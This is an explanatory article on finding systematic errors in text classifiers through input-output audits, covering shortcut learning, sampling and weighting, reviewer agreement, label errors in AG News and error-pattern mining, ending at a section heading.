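# Finding a classifier's unintended behaviour from its inputs and outputs

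## What the audit looks for and what access it needs

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input one or more labels from a fixed list. Banks use classifiers to flag suspicious payments, websites use them to catch abusive comments, and news services use them to sort stories. Suppose a news classifier uses the labels World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, and its predictions are correct for 92% of stories. It gives each label a score between 0 and 1, which people often read as the label's probability, and predicts the label with the highest score. But when a football club sells bonds to pay for a new stadium, the classifier labels the story Sports. The story belongs under Business because it is about borrowing and investors.

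One such mistake would hardly matter, but if the classifier makes it for most business stories that name a club, readers of the Business feed lose a whole kind of story. They are unlikely to notice, because nothing on the page shows that stories are missing. A systematic error is one that recurs on inputs sharing a describable property. An input-output audit (also called a black-box audit) is a study of a model that uses only its inputs and outputs. It can find systematic errors without the model's code or any knowledge of its internal calculations, so it is useful to the many people who rely on a classifier that somebody else built.

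### Why 92% accuracy can hide the fault

Overall accuracy is an average over all stories, and a small group of stories barely moves an average. A group of inputs that share a describable property is a slice. Auditors define a slice with a predicate, a statement that is true or false of each input, such as "is a business story and names a sports club". Suppose that 2% of incoming stories fall into that slice, and that the classifier gets 43% of them right, against 93% of everything else. The first line below gives the accuracy as it stands, the second the accuracy after a complete repair:

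0.98 × 93% + 0.02 × 43% = 92%

0.98 × 93% + 0.02 × 93% = 93%

So a fault that misfiles more than half of the slice lowers overall accuracy by only one percentage point. A reviewer who checks 500 stories could not reliably detect a drop that small, since the standard error of a 92% accuracy at that sample size is about 1.2 points.

Real classifiers show much the same gap. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT, a widely used language model, to detect toxic comments, and its average accuracy was 92.6%. When they split the comments into 16 groups, by label (toxic or not) and by which of eight demographic identities a comment mentioned, accuracy in the worst group was 59.0%.

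A larger test set does not help much if it comes from the same source as the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same misleading regularities as the training data, so accuracy stays high and overstates how well the model will do elsewhere.

### How a word comes to decide a label

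Developers train a classifier on many labelled stories rather than giving it a definition of Business. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The University of Pennsylvania's *Case study #2* (2014), a course exercise, works through a version simple enough to do by hand. For each word, the method divides its frequency in twenty years of New York Times sports stories by its frequency in the newspaper's business stories, and takes the logarithm. A positive result counts towards Sports and a negative one towards Business. "League" appears about 1,833 times per million words of sports coverage and 40 times per million words of business coverage, so its value is 3.8. "Lawsuits" gets −2.8 and "business" gets −2.4.

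The method classifies a text by adding up the values of its words. The exercise tries this on the opening sentence of a story about a baseball player who dropped his lawsuits against the league and the players' union. The total is 26.1, so the method correctly classifies the sentence as Sports, even though "lawsuits" counts heavily against Sports.

That sum doesn't separate the subject of a story from the names that happen to occur in it. If "league" and "business" were the only informative words in a sentence, the total would be 3.8 − 2.4 = 1.4 and the classifier would label the sentence Sports, whatever it was about. A report on a club's bond issue is likely to mention the league, the players and last season's results, and enough of these words will outweigh the financial ones.

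Modern classifiers take word order and context into account, but their training still allows the same mistake. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that the training task rewards correct labels without specifying how the model should reach them. A cue is a property of the input, such as a club's name, that is suspected of affecting the prediction. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the data but does not make the label correct. It counts as a shortcut once someone has shown that the model uses it.

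According to the survey, some spurious correlations exist in the world (clubs appear mostly in sports coverage), while others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Training often favours the shortcut because it is easier to learn than the relevant features, or because those features are noisier. Very large models may also memorise the exceptions. A few correctly labelled stories about club finance in the training data may therefore not teach the model what makes a story Business.

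### Where the concern comes from

Psychologists met this problem long before computer scientists did. In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse named Hans appeared to read, count and do sums, tapping out the answers with its hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Pfungst describes how he varied what the horse could see and what the questioner knew, then compared the answers. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly 98% of the time when the questioner knew it and 8% of the time when nobody present did. The corresponding results for sums were 29 out of 31 and 3 out of 31. With large blinders on, Hans got 89% right when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. The horse was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made involuntarily when the taps reached the right number.

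In an earlier set of trials, Hans wore smaller blinders. In 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner, and Hans got 72% of those right. The horse's owner counted such trials as ones in which Hans could not see, which made it seem that he needed no visual signs. Tests on text can go wrong in the same way. If a test does not fully remove the cue, a correct answer is no evidence that the model can do without it.

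The concern became prominent for language datasets around 2018, through a task called natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). Crowd workers had written the hypotheses. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done little better than guessing, but it got 67% right on SNLI, one of the main datasets, where always choosing the most common label gets 34%.

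The workers often saved effort by producing contradictions with added words such as "nobody" or "never", and entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The example in their instructions made this kind of replacement, which probably encouraged them. Gururangan and colleagues then tested three full models, which saw the premise as well as the hypothesis. The best scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but only 72.7% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. They stress that these patterns, which they call annotation artifacts, do not make any particular example incorrect. The sample as a whole is skewed, so checking examples one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

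This problem affects more than one dataset. In 2018, Poliak and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten datasets, as reported in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019). Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not seem to solve the problem, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar artifacts in machine-written examples.

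### Five things that look alike in a log

For each story, an audit log records the classifier's prediction and a reference label, which is the label reviewers judge correct under a written rule. If the two differ, the row counts as an error. A mismatch can have at least five causes, only some of which are problems with the classifier.

A wrong label may be a random error. For example, the classifier might label a story about a trade agreement Sci/Tech but get other trade stories right, with nothing connecting this story to its other mistakes. "Random" here means that the error fits no pattern anyone can describe, though the classifier may well repeat it every time it receives that exact story.

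An auditor can't tell from a single row whether an error is systematic. If a business story about a club's bond issue is misfiled, the error only looks systematic after the auditor checks more business stories and finds that the error rate differs between those that name clubs and those that don't.

Sometimes the reference label is wrong. If a tired reviewer labels an ordinary business story Sports, the classifier's correct answer is logged as an error. A second reading against the rule will usually catch this. It is worse when the reviewers make the same mistake as the classifier. If a sports club's name leads them to label a story about the club's bonds Sports, their label matches the classifier's and the log shows no error.

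There are also disputes over what the label means. Two careful reviewers may reread the story and still disagree because the rule doesn't specify whether Business includes a sports club's finances. In the New York Times data behind the Pennsylvania exercise, the label records which desk produced a story, which may differ from its subject. Repairing the model can't settle such disputes, so the rule has to be clarified first. Some datasets record such disagreements. ChaosNLI, which Ravuru and Srivastava used to check an automated judge, holds several people's labels for each example.

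Finally, the incoming stories may have changed since training. The Pennsylvania exercise used training data between 7 and 27 years older than the stories it classified, a gap described there as a serious problem for news. Usually, errors rise after a certain date while the classifier still labels older stories correctly. But this explanation can overlap with a systematic error. If clubs seldom issued bonds when the developers trained the classifier, a shortcut based on club names did little harm until clubs began to borrow. Auditors should therefore check both the date and the slice before settling on a cause.

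### Levels of access

How far an auditor can separate these cases depends on what the classifier's owner makes available.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Count errors, compare slices, see whether a changed story gets a different label | Shifts too small to change the label |
| Scores | See the Sports score rise from 0.55 to 0.90 while the label stays the same | Why the score rose |
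| Free choice of inputs | Write or alter stories so that one cue changes and the rest stays put | How often such stories arrive in practice |
| Production logs | Measure how often each kind of story and error occurs in real use | What the classifier would do with stories that never arrived |
| Training data | Count which words accompany which labels and list the suspicious ones | Which of those words the trained model uses |

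Having one of these kinds of access does not imply having another. Someone inside the news service may have years of logs but no way to submit test stories, while the reverse may be true of an outside researcher.

Of the five, free choice of inputs matters most for finding causes. Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* defines black-box access as the ability only to query a system on inputs the auditor chooses and observe the outputs. It also describes a precedent from social science, in which researchers answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and found that White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than African-American-sounding names on identical résumés. The equivalent for a classifier is an edit test, which changes one cue in an input without changing its correct label and compares the predictions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues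 that an informative audit almost always requires at least black-box access.

It is less clear whether black-box access includes scores. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, class sampling probabilities as "grey-box" access, meaning a limited view of a system's inner workings. But Cen and Alur's example of an audited system returns a creditworthiness measure between 0 and 1. If a classifier returns scores to its ordinary users, it seems reasonable to treat the scores as outputs. An auditor can work with labels alone, but will generally need more test stories to detect the same effect.

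Logs have the advantage of recording real use. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, allows test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that auditors are not allowed to infer a candidate's missing race or sex, so even a large log can contain too few usable rows. A news audit is easier in this respect because the auditor can tell from the text whether a story names a club.

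Training data are, strictly speaking, outside an input-output audit. They can suggest unintended behaviours to test for, but they are weak evidence that a model has those behaviours, because models trained on the same data can behave differently. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten surface patterns associated with particular labels in a language-inference dataset, then tested two models trained on it. BERT relied on nine of the patterns, and RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six.

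Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit also needs access to a model's internals and development records, partly because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. This is a fair objection to any claim that an audit has found every fault, but it matters less for a narrow question, such as whether a club's name makes the classifier label business stories as Sports. An auditor can begin to answer that question with a sample of production logs and the freedom to submit any input, provided that the test stories go to the same version of the classifier that handles live ones.

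### The order of work

The auditor first collects stories, predictions and reference labels, and searches them for slices where errors concentrate. The auditor then reads the errors in a slice to find a cue they seem to share, and writes it down as a predicate so that other people can apply it in the same way. The next step is to run edit tests, which change the cue, together with control edits, which are changes of the same kind and size that leave the cue in place. Without the control edits, the auditor cannot tell whether the prediction changed because of the cue or because any edit would have changed it. The auditor should estimate how often the fault occurs in live use only after this step, since an auditor who has named the wrong cue will count the wrong stories. Once the developers have repaired the classifier, the auditor runs a test suite, a fixed set of inputs with expected outputs,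 on the new version and every later one.

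## Collecting stories, predictions and correct labels

In the running example, whose figures are all invented, the news service receives 40,000 stories a month. The auditor draws 2,000 of them at random from the production logs, and 500 of these have the reference label Business.

For each story, the auditor keeps the predicted label, all four scores, the date, the classifier's version and the text exactly as the classifier received it. The exact text matters because many classifiers read only the start of a long story. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) built a classifier for 17 news topics and cut every article to its first 512 words, the most that type of model can take. If a story mentions the bond issue only after the cut, a reviewer who reads the whole story will base the correct label on a passage the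 classifier never received.

### Random and stratified draws

In a random draw, every logged story has the same chance of selection, so any percentage in the sample estimates the same percentage in the traffic. The auditor should draw from the whole month, since the first 2,000 stories of a Monday would include too much weekend football. At 92% accuracy, a sample of 2,000 should contain about 160 errors. Business stories that name a club make up 2% of the traffic, so the sample should contain about 40 of them, enough to notice a fault that affects more than half.

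To draw a stratified sample, the auditor divides the logged stories into groups, called strata, and takes a chosen number from each. The auditor has to form the strata from something already in the logs, such as the predicted label or the score, because nobody knows the reference labels yet. The sample then contains more of the stories the auditor wants to read, but it no longer resembles the traffic.

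Suppose that the classifier's highest score is below 0.6 for 4,000 of the month's stories and at least 0.6 for the other 36,000. The auditor draws 1,000 from each group, and the reviewers find 350 errors among the low-score stories and 50 among the rest. That is 400 errors in 2,000 stories, which looks like 80% accuracy. The figure is far too low, because low-score stories make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the traffic. To correct it, the auditor gives each story a weight equal to the number of logged stories it represents. This is 4,000 ÷ 1,000 = 4 for a low-score story and 36,000 ÷ 1,000 = 36 for any other:

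(350 × 4 + 50 × 36) ÷ 40,000 = 3,200 ÷ 40,000 = 8%

An error rate of 8% means 92% accuracy, as before. The auditor can use the same weights to estimate any other rate. For example, to estimate accuracy on Business stories, the auditor divides the total weight of the Business stories that the classifier got right by the total weight of all the Business stories in the sample.

The stratified sample gives the auditor 400 errors to read, compared with about 160 in a random sample of the same size, and its estimate of overall accuracy is almost as precise (a standard error of 0.64 points against 0.61). But only 50 of its errors have a high score, compared with about 90 in the random sample. This is a drawback in this audit because, if a club's name pushes the Sports score up to 0.9, the misfiled stories are in the high-score group.

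Stratifying by predicted label suits the club fault better, because the missing Business stories should be among those the classifier labelled Sports. Kuzman and Ljubešić drew their test set this way, taking up to 18 stories per topic in each of four languages, using topics that the language model GPT-4o had assigned. Sport accounted for about 15% of their training articles and weather for less than 1%, but the two topics had roughly equal shares of the test set. This was a sensible way to test every topic, but it means that GPT-4o's result of 0.72 on that set is not an estimate of its accuracy on ordinary news. Estimating that would require weighting the stories to match each topic's share of ordinary news.

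It is simplest to calculate all rates from the random sample and use any extra stories only for reading. An auditor who wants to combine the two has to record every story's chance of selection when drawing the stories, since it is hard to work out later.

### Writing the rule before seeing the predictions

A story about a club takeover could reasonably count as Business, Sports or both, and whether the classifier has a fault depends on which labels are accepted. If both are accepted, most of the apparent errors disappear. People who have already seen the predictions will find it hard to make this choice fairly. A developer who sees that the classifier predicted Sports may decide that Sports is reasonable enough, while an auditor who hopes to report a fault may decide the opposite. This bias can make the result useless even if both people are honest, so somebody should write down and date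 the rule before anyone opens the predictions.

For the example, the rule could be: "Choose one label, for the main event that the story reports. Ownership, borrowing, earnings and share prices are Business, whatever the organisation does. Results, injuries and player transfers are Sports. If two events get equal space, follow the headline." Under this rule, a story about a takeover is Business, and a match report that mentions the new owner in its last paragraph is Sports. Another news service might prefer a different rule, and its classifier would then have a different error rate.

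Some stories won't fit any of the topic labels, so Kuzman and Ljubešić gave their annotator three extra options, for texts with no clear topic, texts that were not news and entries that contained several texts. They removed the 70 entries, out of 1,199, that were marked this way. An auditor who does the same should report how many stories they removed, because dropping the hardest ones tends to raise the measured accuracy.

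It also helps to try the rule on a small random sample first. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) recommend this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* as a way to find ambiguities, and report that clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement between human coders. The trial stories should come from outside the 2,000, so that the reviewers haven't already seen any of the stories in the real sample.

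### Blind reviewers and their agreement

Reviewers should see only the text of each story. The auditor hides the prediction and scores, removes the publisher's section name (including from the web address, which may contain "/sport/") and shuffles the stories so that reviewers can't infer the strata from their order. It's also better not to tell reviewers that the audit concerns football clubs. If reviewers see the classifier's label and accept it when unsure, some of its errors will go uncounted, most likely on borderline stories such as those about club finance.

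Some annotation projects show annotators the model's labels. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a language model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts and corrected those they disagreed with. The researchers then tried hiding the model's labels, but went back to the first procedure for another 160 texts. That procedure may be acceptable for a general check of a model's output, but it is a poor way to make reference labels for an audit, because nobody can tell whether an unchanged label reflects the annotator's own judgement.

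At least two reviewers should label the same stories independently, before any discussion. Labelling all 2,000 twice takes about 67 hours at a minute per label, so a smaller team might have the second reviewer label only a random few hundred. The percentage of stories on which the two agree is easy to understand, but part of it is luck. A common correction is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

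Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose 40% of the labels are World, 25% Business, 20% Sports and 15% Sci/Tech. Two labels picked at random would differ 71.5% of the time. If the reviewers disagree on 10% of stories, alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.715 = 0.86.

The correction matters most for rare categories. If the reviewers only had to mark the 2% of stories that are about business and name a club, random marks would differ 3.9% of the time. Reviewers who disagreed on 2% of stories would have 98% agreement but an alpha of only 0.49. They would agree mainly on stories that obviously do not qualify.

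Auditors should also calculate alpha for each label, because agreement on one label can be low even when the overall figure is acceptable. Kuzman and Ljubešić's two annotators reached 0.728 overall, above the 0.667 that Krippendorff treats as acceptable. Agreement was above 0.90 for sport. It averaged only 0.43 for economy, business and finance, counting GPT-4o as a third annotator. When one of the annotators labelled the same texts again without seeing the earlier labels, alpha between the two rounds was 0.796, so some of the disagreement between people is probably inconsistency. If agreement on Business is this low under the auditor's rule, the auditor should improve the rule before attributing errors to the classifier.

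When two reviewers disagree, a third can decide, but the log should keep both reviewers' labels. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) describes a stricter procedure for checking suspicious labels in collections of customer reviews. Five workers read each review, and the existing label stands if at least three of them support it. Otherwise, three must agree on a replacement, or the review is marked as having no agreement. An audit can also keep a no-agreement category and report accuracy with and without the disputed stories.

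Even careful reviewers leave some mistakes in the labels. If they mislabel 3% of the 2,000 stories at random, about 55 of those mistakes will fall on stories that the classifier got right. The classifier also made 160 real errors, so roughly a quarter of the mismatches between its predictions and the labels would be reviewers' mistakes.

### Label errors in AG News

AG News is a public dataset with the same four labels as the example, and researchers often use it to test text classifiers. According to its description in the TensorFlow software library, the stories come from a collection of more than a million articles that an academic search engine gathered from over 2,000 news sources. Several people have published lists of AG News stories whose labels look wrong. These lists show how easily one can mistake a wrong label for a model error.

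Rubrix's *Find label errors with cleanlab*, a tutorial for a data-review tool, explains how to make such a list. It trains a simple classifier on word counts and compares the classifier's scores with the test labels. A program called cleanlab then picks out about 600 stories whose labels look doubtful, over 8% of the test set, and ranks them by how likely the label is to be wrong. The list includes most of the classifier's apparent errors, since the classifier disagrees with only about 10% of the labels. The tutorial describes the top entries as clear label errors and those near the end as ambiguous.

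In one public list of this kind, the first entry is a report on the Philippines mourning the victims of a school siege in Russia. The dataset's label is Sci/Tech, and the classifier chose World. Fifteen of the first twenty entries are labelled World although they report sport or business news, including a baseball result and several reports on the stock market. Perhaps the World label sometimes covered top stories on any subject. Because these label errors follow a pattern, an auditor who trusted the labels would conclude that the classifier has a systematic error on American sports results, when it had labelled them correctly.

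Another public list ranks test stories by how badly a different classifier's scores fit the dataset's labels. The top story is about a fall in Manchester United's share price. The dataset labels it Sports, but the classifier labelled it Business. A story lower on the list, about the investor Malcolm Glazer buying more shares in the same club, has the label World. Another, about the purchase of the Milwaukee Brewers baseball team, has the label Business, but the classifier labelled it Sports. No single rule explains all three labels. A classifier that labelled every story about the ownership or shares of a sports team as Business would be wrong on two of the three, according to the dataset.

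Some of the suspect labels in these lists are correct. In a third list, a classifier gave Sports a score above 0.999 for a story about the death of the world's oldest man, and it also chose Sports for a story about a dinosaur's hunting method. The dataset's labels, World and Sci/Tech respectively, look correct, so these are real model errors. Somebody has to read each entry to tell label errors from model errors.

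Lists of suspected label errors also miss some. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An automatic check had left 89% of the images unflagged, but expert reviewers found that around 16% of these were mislabelled. This raised the estimated share of label errors from 6% to nearly 20%. Photographs often show several objects, so the figure probably doesn't apply to news. In either case, though, an auditor who rereads only the mismatches will correct the errors that count against the classifier and leave those that count in its favour. The second reading should therefore include a random sample of the matches, mixed in so that reviewers can't tell which are which.

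Relabelling does not guarantee better labels either. *NoisyAG-News* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for studying labelling errors that depend on the text, gives three human labels to each of 50,000 AG News training stories. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) counts 37.8% of the worst set of labels as wrong. That set is a deliberately bad case, but it shows how often human labels can be wrong even with only four options.

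### Working without reference labels

An auditor who can't pay reviewers can use the publisher's section tags instead. Kuzman and Ljubešić note that many news datasets take their topics from publishers' websites. But a tag may record which desk produced a story, as in the New York Times data described earlier. If a newspaper's sports desk reports a club's bond issue and the classifier predicts Sports, the prediction matches the tag and the auditor finds no error. The problem is worse if the developers trained the classifier on the same tags, because it may have learned the error from them.

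A second classifier can also help. When each story has only one correct label, a disagreement between the two classifiers shows that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because classifiers can share shortcuts. BERT and RoBERTa had at least five in common in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment, and a second classifier trained on similar news may well make the same mistake about football clubs.

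Language models are now the most serious alternative to human reviewers. Nakamura and colleagues repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 randomly chosen texts from each. Thirteen language models and three human coders followed the same written instructions, and the coders did not discuss hard cases. Except for one older and weaker model, the language models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. When the coders disagreed about a text, the models were also more likely to disagree, which suggests that the difficulty often lay in the text or the instructions.

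This is good evidence that a current model can replace an attentive reviewer on similar tasks, but it has limits for a news audit. The tasks had only two possible labels, and the human coders were the three researchers themselves. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model and a person can both mislabel a story about a club's bond issue as Sports.

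Results elsewhere depend on the task. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied evaluative language, the ways writers express attitudes, and found agreement too low for either human or machine labels to be reliable training data. The language model still did better than trainee linguists and about as well as a senior researcher. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, judged whether answers to problems from three collections were correct. It matched the human judgements in 90.9% to 94.8% of cases. Even so, the remaining 5% to 9% is about the size of the 8% error rate that the auditor of the news classifier wants to measure.

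Consistency can also give false reassurance. When Kuzman and Ljubešić had GPT-4o label the same texts twice, the alpha between the two rounds was 0.934, well above the human annotator's 0.796. A model that misreads club finance stories the same way every time would score just as well. They also trained their smaller classifier on GPT-4o's labels, so an auditor who used GPT-4o to review that classifier would count every mistake it had inherited as correct. The auditor should therefore ask how the developers obtained their training labels and choose a labelling model that had no part in them.

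A reasonable compromise is to have several language models label all 2,000 stories under the written rule. People then read the stories on which the models disagree, as Nakamura and colleagues suggest, and a random sample of the rest. For this audit, the human sample should include plenty of business stories that name clubs, because overall agreement would be little guide to how well those stories are labelled.

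### How many stories are enough

A random sample can only reveal faults that occur in it. If a fault affects a fraction p of stories, the chance that a random sample of n stories contains no affected story is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of stories affected | Chance of at least one case in 2,000 | Stories needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | about 300 |
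| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | about 30,000 |

A single error is seldom enough to reveal a pattern. A fault that affects 1 story in 1,000 will probably appear in the sample, but it has only about a 5% chance of appearing five or more times. The club fault is much easier to find because the sample should contain more than 20 cases of it.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate when reviewers find no cases. If the true rate were 0.15%, a sample of 2,000 would contain no cases about 5% of the time, since 0.9985²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.15%, which would still allow up to 60 such stories a month. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit. For a fault that can affect only Business stories, the relevant sample is the 500 with that label, and the limit is 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%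 of Business stories. These limits assume that the reviewers would recognise any case in the sample and that the month was typical.

Most teams can't read 30,000 stories by hand. A language model makes the task affordable. GPT-4o labelled 29,000 texts for Kuzman and Ljubešić in about six hours for roughly €230. But a model that mislabelled only 1% of 30,000 stories would produce about 300 wrong labels, and a team looking for a fault that affects 1 story in 10,000 would have to find about three real cases among them. For faults this rare, searching the logs for a suspected kind of story, or writing some and submitting them, makes more sense than further enlarging the random sample.

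## Finding the groups of inputs where errors concentrate

The random sample of 2,000 stories contains 160 errors. To see which labels the classifier confuses, the auditor counts the stories for each combination of reference label and prediction. The result is a confusion table:

| Reference label | Predicted World | Predicted Business | Predicted Sports | Predicted Sci/Tech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
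| World | 758 | 20 | 9 | 13 | 800 |
| Business | 6 | 440 | 40 | 14 | 500 |
| Sports | 10 | 6 | 380 | 4 | 400 |
| Sci/Tech | 14 | 18 | 6 | 262 | 300 |

The diagonal cells, from 758 down to 262, hold the correct predictions. The other 12 cells hold the 160 errors, an average of 13 each, but 40 of them are in one cell, for Business stories that the classifier labelled Sports.

Large rows tend to have large counts, so the auditor should also divide each count by its row total. The classifier labelled 8% of Business stories as Sports. The next highest rate is 6%, for Sci/Tech stories labelled as Business. These rates are similar, but the errors between Business and Sci/Tech occur in both directions (18 and 14), which is expected if many stories about technology companies could reasonably have either label. In contrast, the classifier labelled 40 Business stories as Sports and only 6 Sports stories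 as Business. An unclear boundary would probably cause errors in both directions, so this imbalance suggests that something in certain Business stories causes the classifier to label them as Sports. It could also mean that the developers trained the classifier under a different rule, which put club finance under Sports. The auditor can't tell which explanation is right from the table, and has to read the stories.

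### Reading the cell in order of score

The auditor sorts the 40 stories by their Sports score, from highest to lowest. The top story might be about a club's stadium bonds, with a Sports score of 0.96 and a Business score of 0.02, which makes it a confident error. The bottom story might be about a sportswear company. Its scores of 0.44 and 0.41 make it a near miss, which a small change in wording might have corrected.

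*Azimuth* (Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2022), which describes an open-source tool for error analysis, gives advice on interpreting this difference. Near misses can be a sign of overlapping classes, or of gaps that more training examples might fill. The errors left after filtering out near misses often point to wrong reference labels or badly defined classes. So the auditor should check the high-scoring stories against the written rule before concluding that the classifier is wrong.

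Wrong labels can account for a large share of such errors. In *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024) collected reviews that five classifiers had all got wrong. Eight people judged 60 reviews from each of three datasets, and blamed the dataset's label for about 33% of the errors in Amazon product reviews and 16% in one of the two film-review datasets. The Amazon labels came from customers' star ratings, which may not match what the customer wrote. The news reviewers labelled the text itself, following a rule, so they probably made fewer mistakes, but any they did make are likely to be among the confident errors.

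The auditor notes beside each remaining story what might have led the classifier to choose Sports, such as a club's name, a match result in the last paragraph, or many sporting metaphors in a financial report. The errors in one cell can come from several faults. De Andrade and colleagues found that sarcasm explained over 23% of the errors on film reviews, while mixed opinions explained 40% of those on product reviews.

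The auditor should also read some of the 440 Business stories the classifier got right, starting with those that have the highest Sports scores. Nearly all the 40 errors will mention money, but so will nearly all the correct stories, and an auditor who reads only the errors may not notice that the two groups are alike in this way. A property is worth following up if it is much more common among the errors than among the correct stories.

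One person can read 40 stories in an hour or two. Automatic methods become useful when there are thousands of errors, a fault spread over several cells, or many labels. With the 17 news topics that Kuzman and Ljubešić used, the table would have 272 cells for errors.

### Slices from metadata and simple tags

The simplest method is to group the stories by information already in the log, such as date, publisher, length or classifier version, and calculate the error rate in each group. This can reveal, for example, that errors are more common among stories too long for the classifier to read in full. If the log records which desk produced each story, the auditor might find that Business stories from the sports desk have a high error rate. If the classifier receives only the text, the desk itself can't be the cue, but the auditor can use it to choose which stories to read.

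Simple rules can add more groups. Azimuth attaches "smart tags" to texts that, for example, are very short, lack a verb, or closely resemble texts with a different label. It can run from a file of predictions, though some of its features need the model. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compiles 38 features for the same purpose, including sentence length, negation, tense and the number of organisations a text mentions.

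These tags are easy to apply and understand, but they only cover properties that someone thought of in advance. For example, none of the 38 features would separate a football club from a bank, since both are organisations. Some combinations of features can also have high error rates by chance, because 38 yes-or-no features would form 703 pairs. The auditor should therefore run a significance test before relying on any pair.

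### Patterns of words

An auditor can search for words that are more common in misclassified texts than in correctly classified ones, instead of choosing the groups in advance. This needs only the texts and a record of which predictions were wrong. But a simple search returns far too many words, and many of them describe the same errors. For example, "league", "season" and "stadium" may all come from the same ten stories.

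*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) introduced PREMISE, an algorithm that chooses the set of patterns that gives the shortest description of the data. A pattern is a word or a combination of words. In the paper's example, the combination of "how" and "many" was common in the questions about pictures that one model answered wrongly, so the model apparently had trouble counting.

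The idea of a shortest description is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the auditor runs the search on the 500 Business stories, of which the classifier got 60 wrong, and that "league" occurs in 30 of them. To tell someone which 30, the auditor has to single out one of all the possible sets of 30 stories. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k stories from n. The message then takes log₂ C(500, 30) bits. If the other person already knows which predictions were wrong, the auditor can list the wrong and right ones separately. Suppose "league" occurs in 20 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones:

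Together: log₂ C(500, 30) ≈ 160 bits

Separately: log₂ C(60, 20) + log₂ C(440, 10) ≈ 118 bits

Splitting the list saves 42 bits because "league" is concentrated among the errors. But describing each added pattern also takes bits. Picking out one word from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes about 13, and fixed overhead brings the total to roughly 30, so "league" is worth including. Suppose "quarter" also occurs in 30 stories, but only 4 of them are errors, close to the 12% error rate of all Business stories. Splitting its list saves only about 2 bits, so PREMISE would leave "quarter" out.

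There are too many possible pattern sets to try them all, so PREMISE builds one step by step. It starts with no patterns beyond the individual words. In each round it considers single words, pairs of words, and extensions or mergers of the patterns it already has. It discards candidates whose link with the errors fails a statistical test, adds the one that shortens the description most, and stops when no candidate shortens it further. A second pattern that covers the same inputs barely shortens the description, so the final list stays short. PREMISE can also treat related words as alternatives, so one pattern can combine "what" with any of "color", "colors" or "colour".

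Hedderich and colleagues compared PREMISE with several other methods on artificial data with planted patterns. PREMISE recovered nearly all of the patterns, while most of the other methods did poorly as the vocabulary grew or as errors became rarer. On real data consisting of questions about pictures, two of the other methods returned hundreds or thousands of patterns, too many for a person to interpret.

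They also studied a model that marks names in text. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly marked names, fell from 0.93 on its training dataset to 0.61 on a more varied one. PREMISE found 190 patterns in the errors. One group, with words such as "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel", came from Bible excerpts in which nobody had marked the names, so the fault was in the dataset. Training the model further on 250 sentences that contained the top 50 patterns raised its score to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for randomly chosen sentences. This is good evidence that the patterns were useful as a whole, though it doesn't show that any one of them caused the errors.

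In the news audit, the method may miss the club names, because each may occur in only one or two of the 40 misfiled stories, which is too few to save any bits. The search would more likely return words that the stories share, such as "league" or "stadium", and the auditor would have to notice the clubs. Searching the Business stories separately, as in the calculation above, also helps. Over the whole sample, most stories containing "league" are Sports stories that the classifier got right, and they would hide the pattern. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) provides a Python library for the method, called PyPremise.

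### Clusters of similar texts

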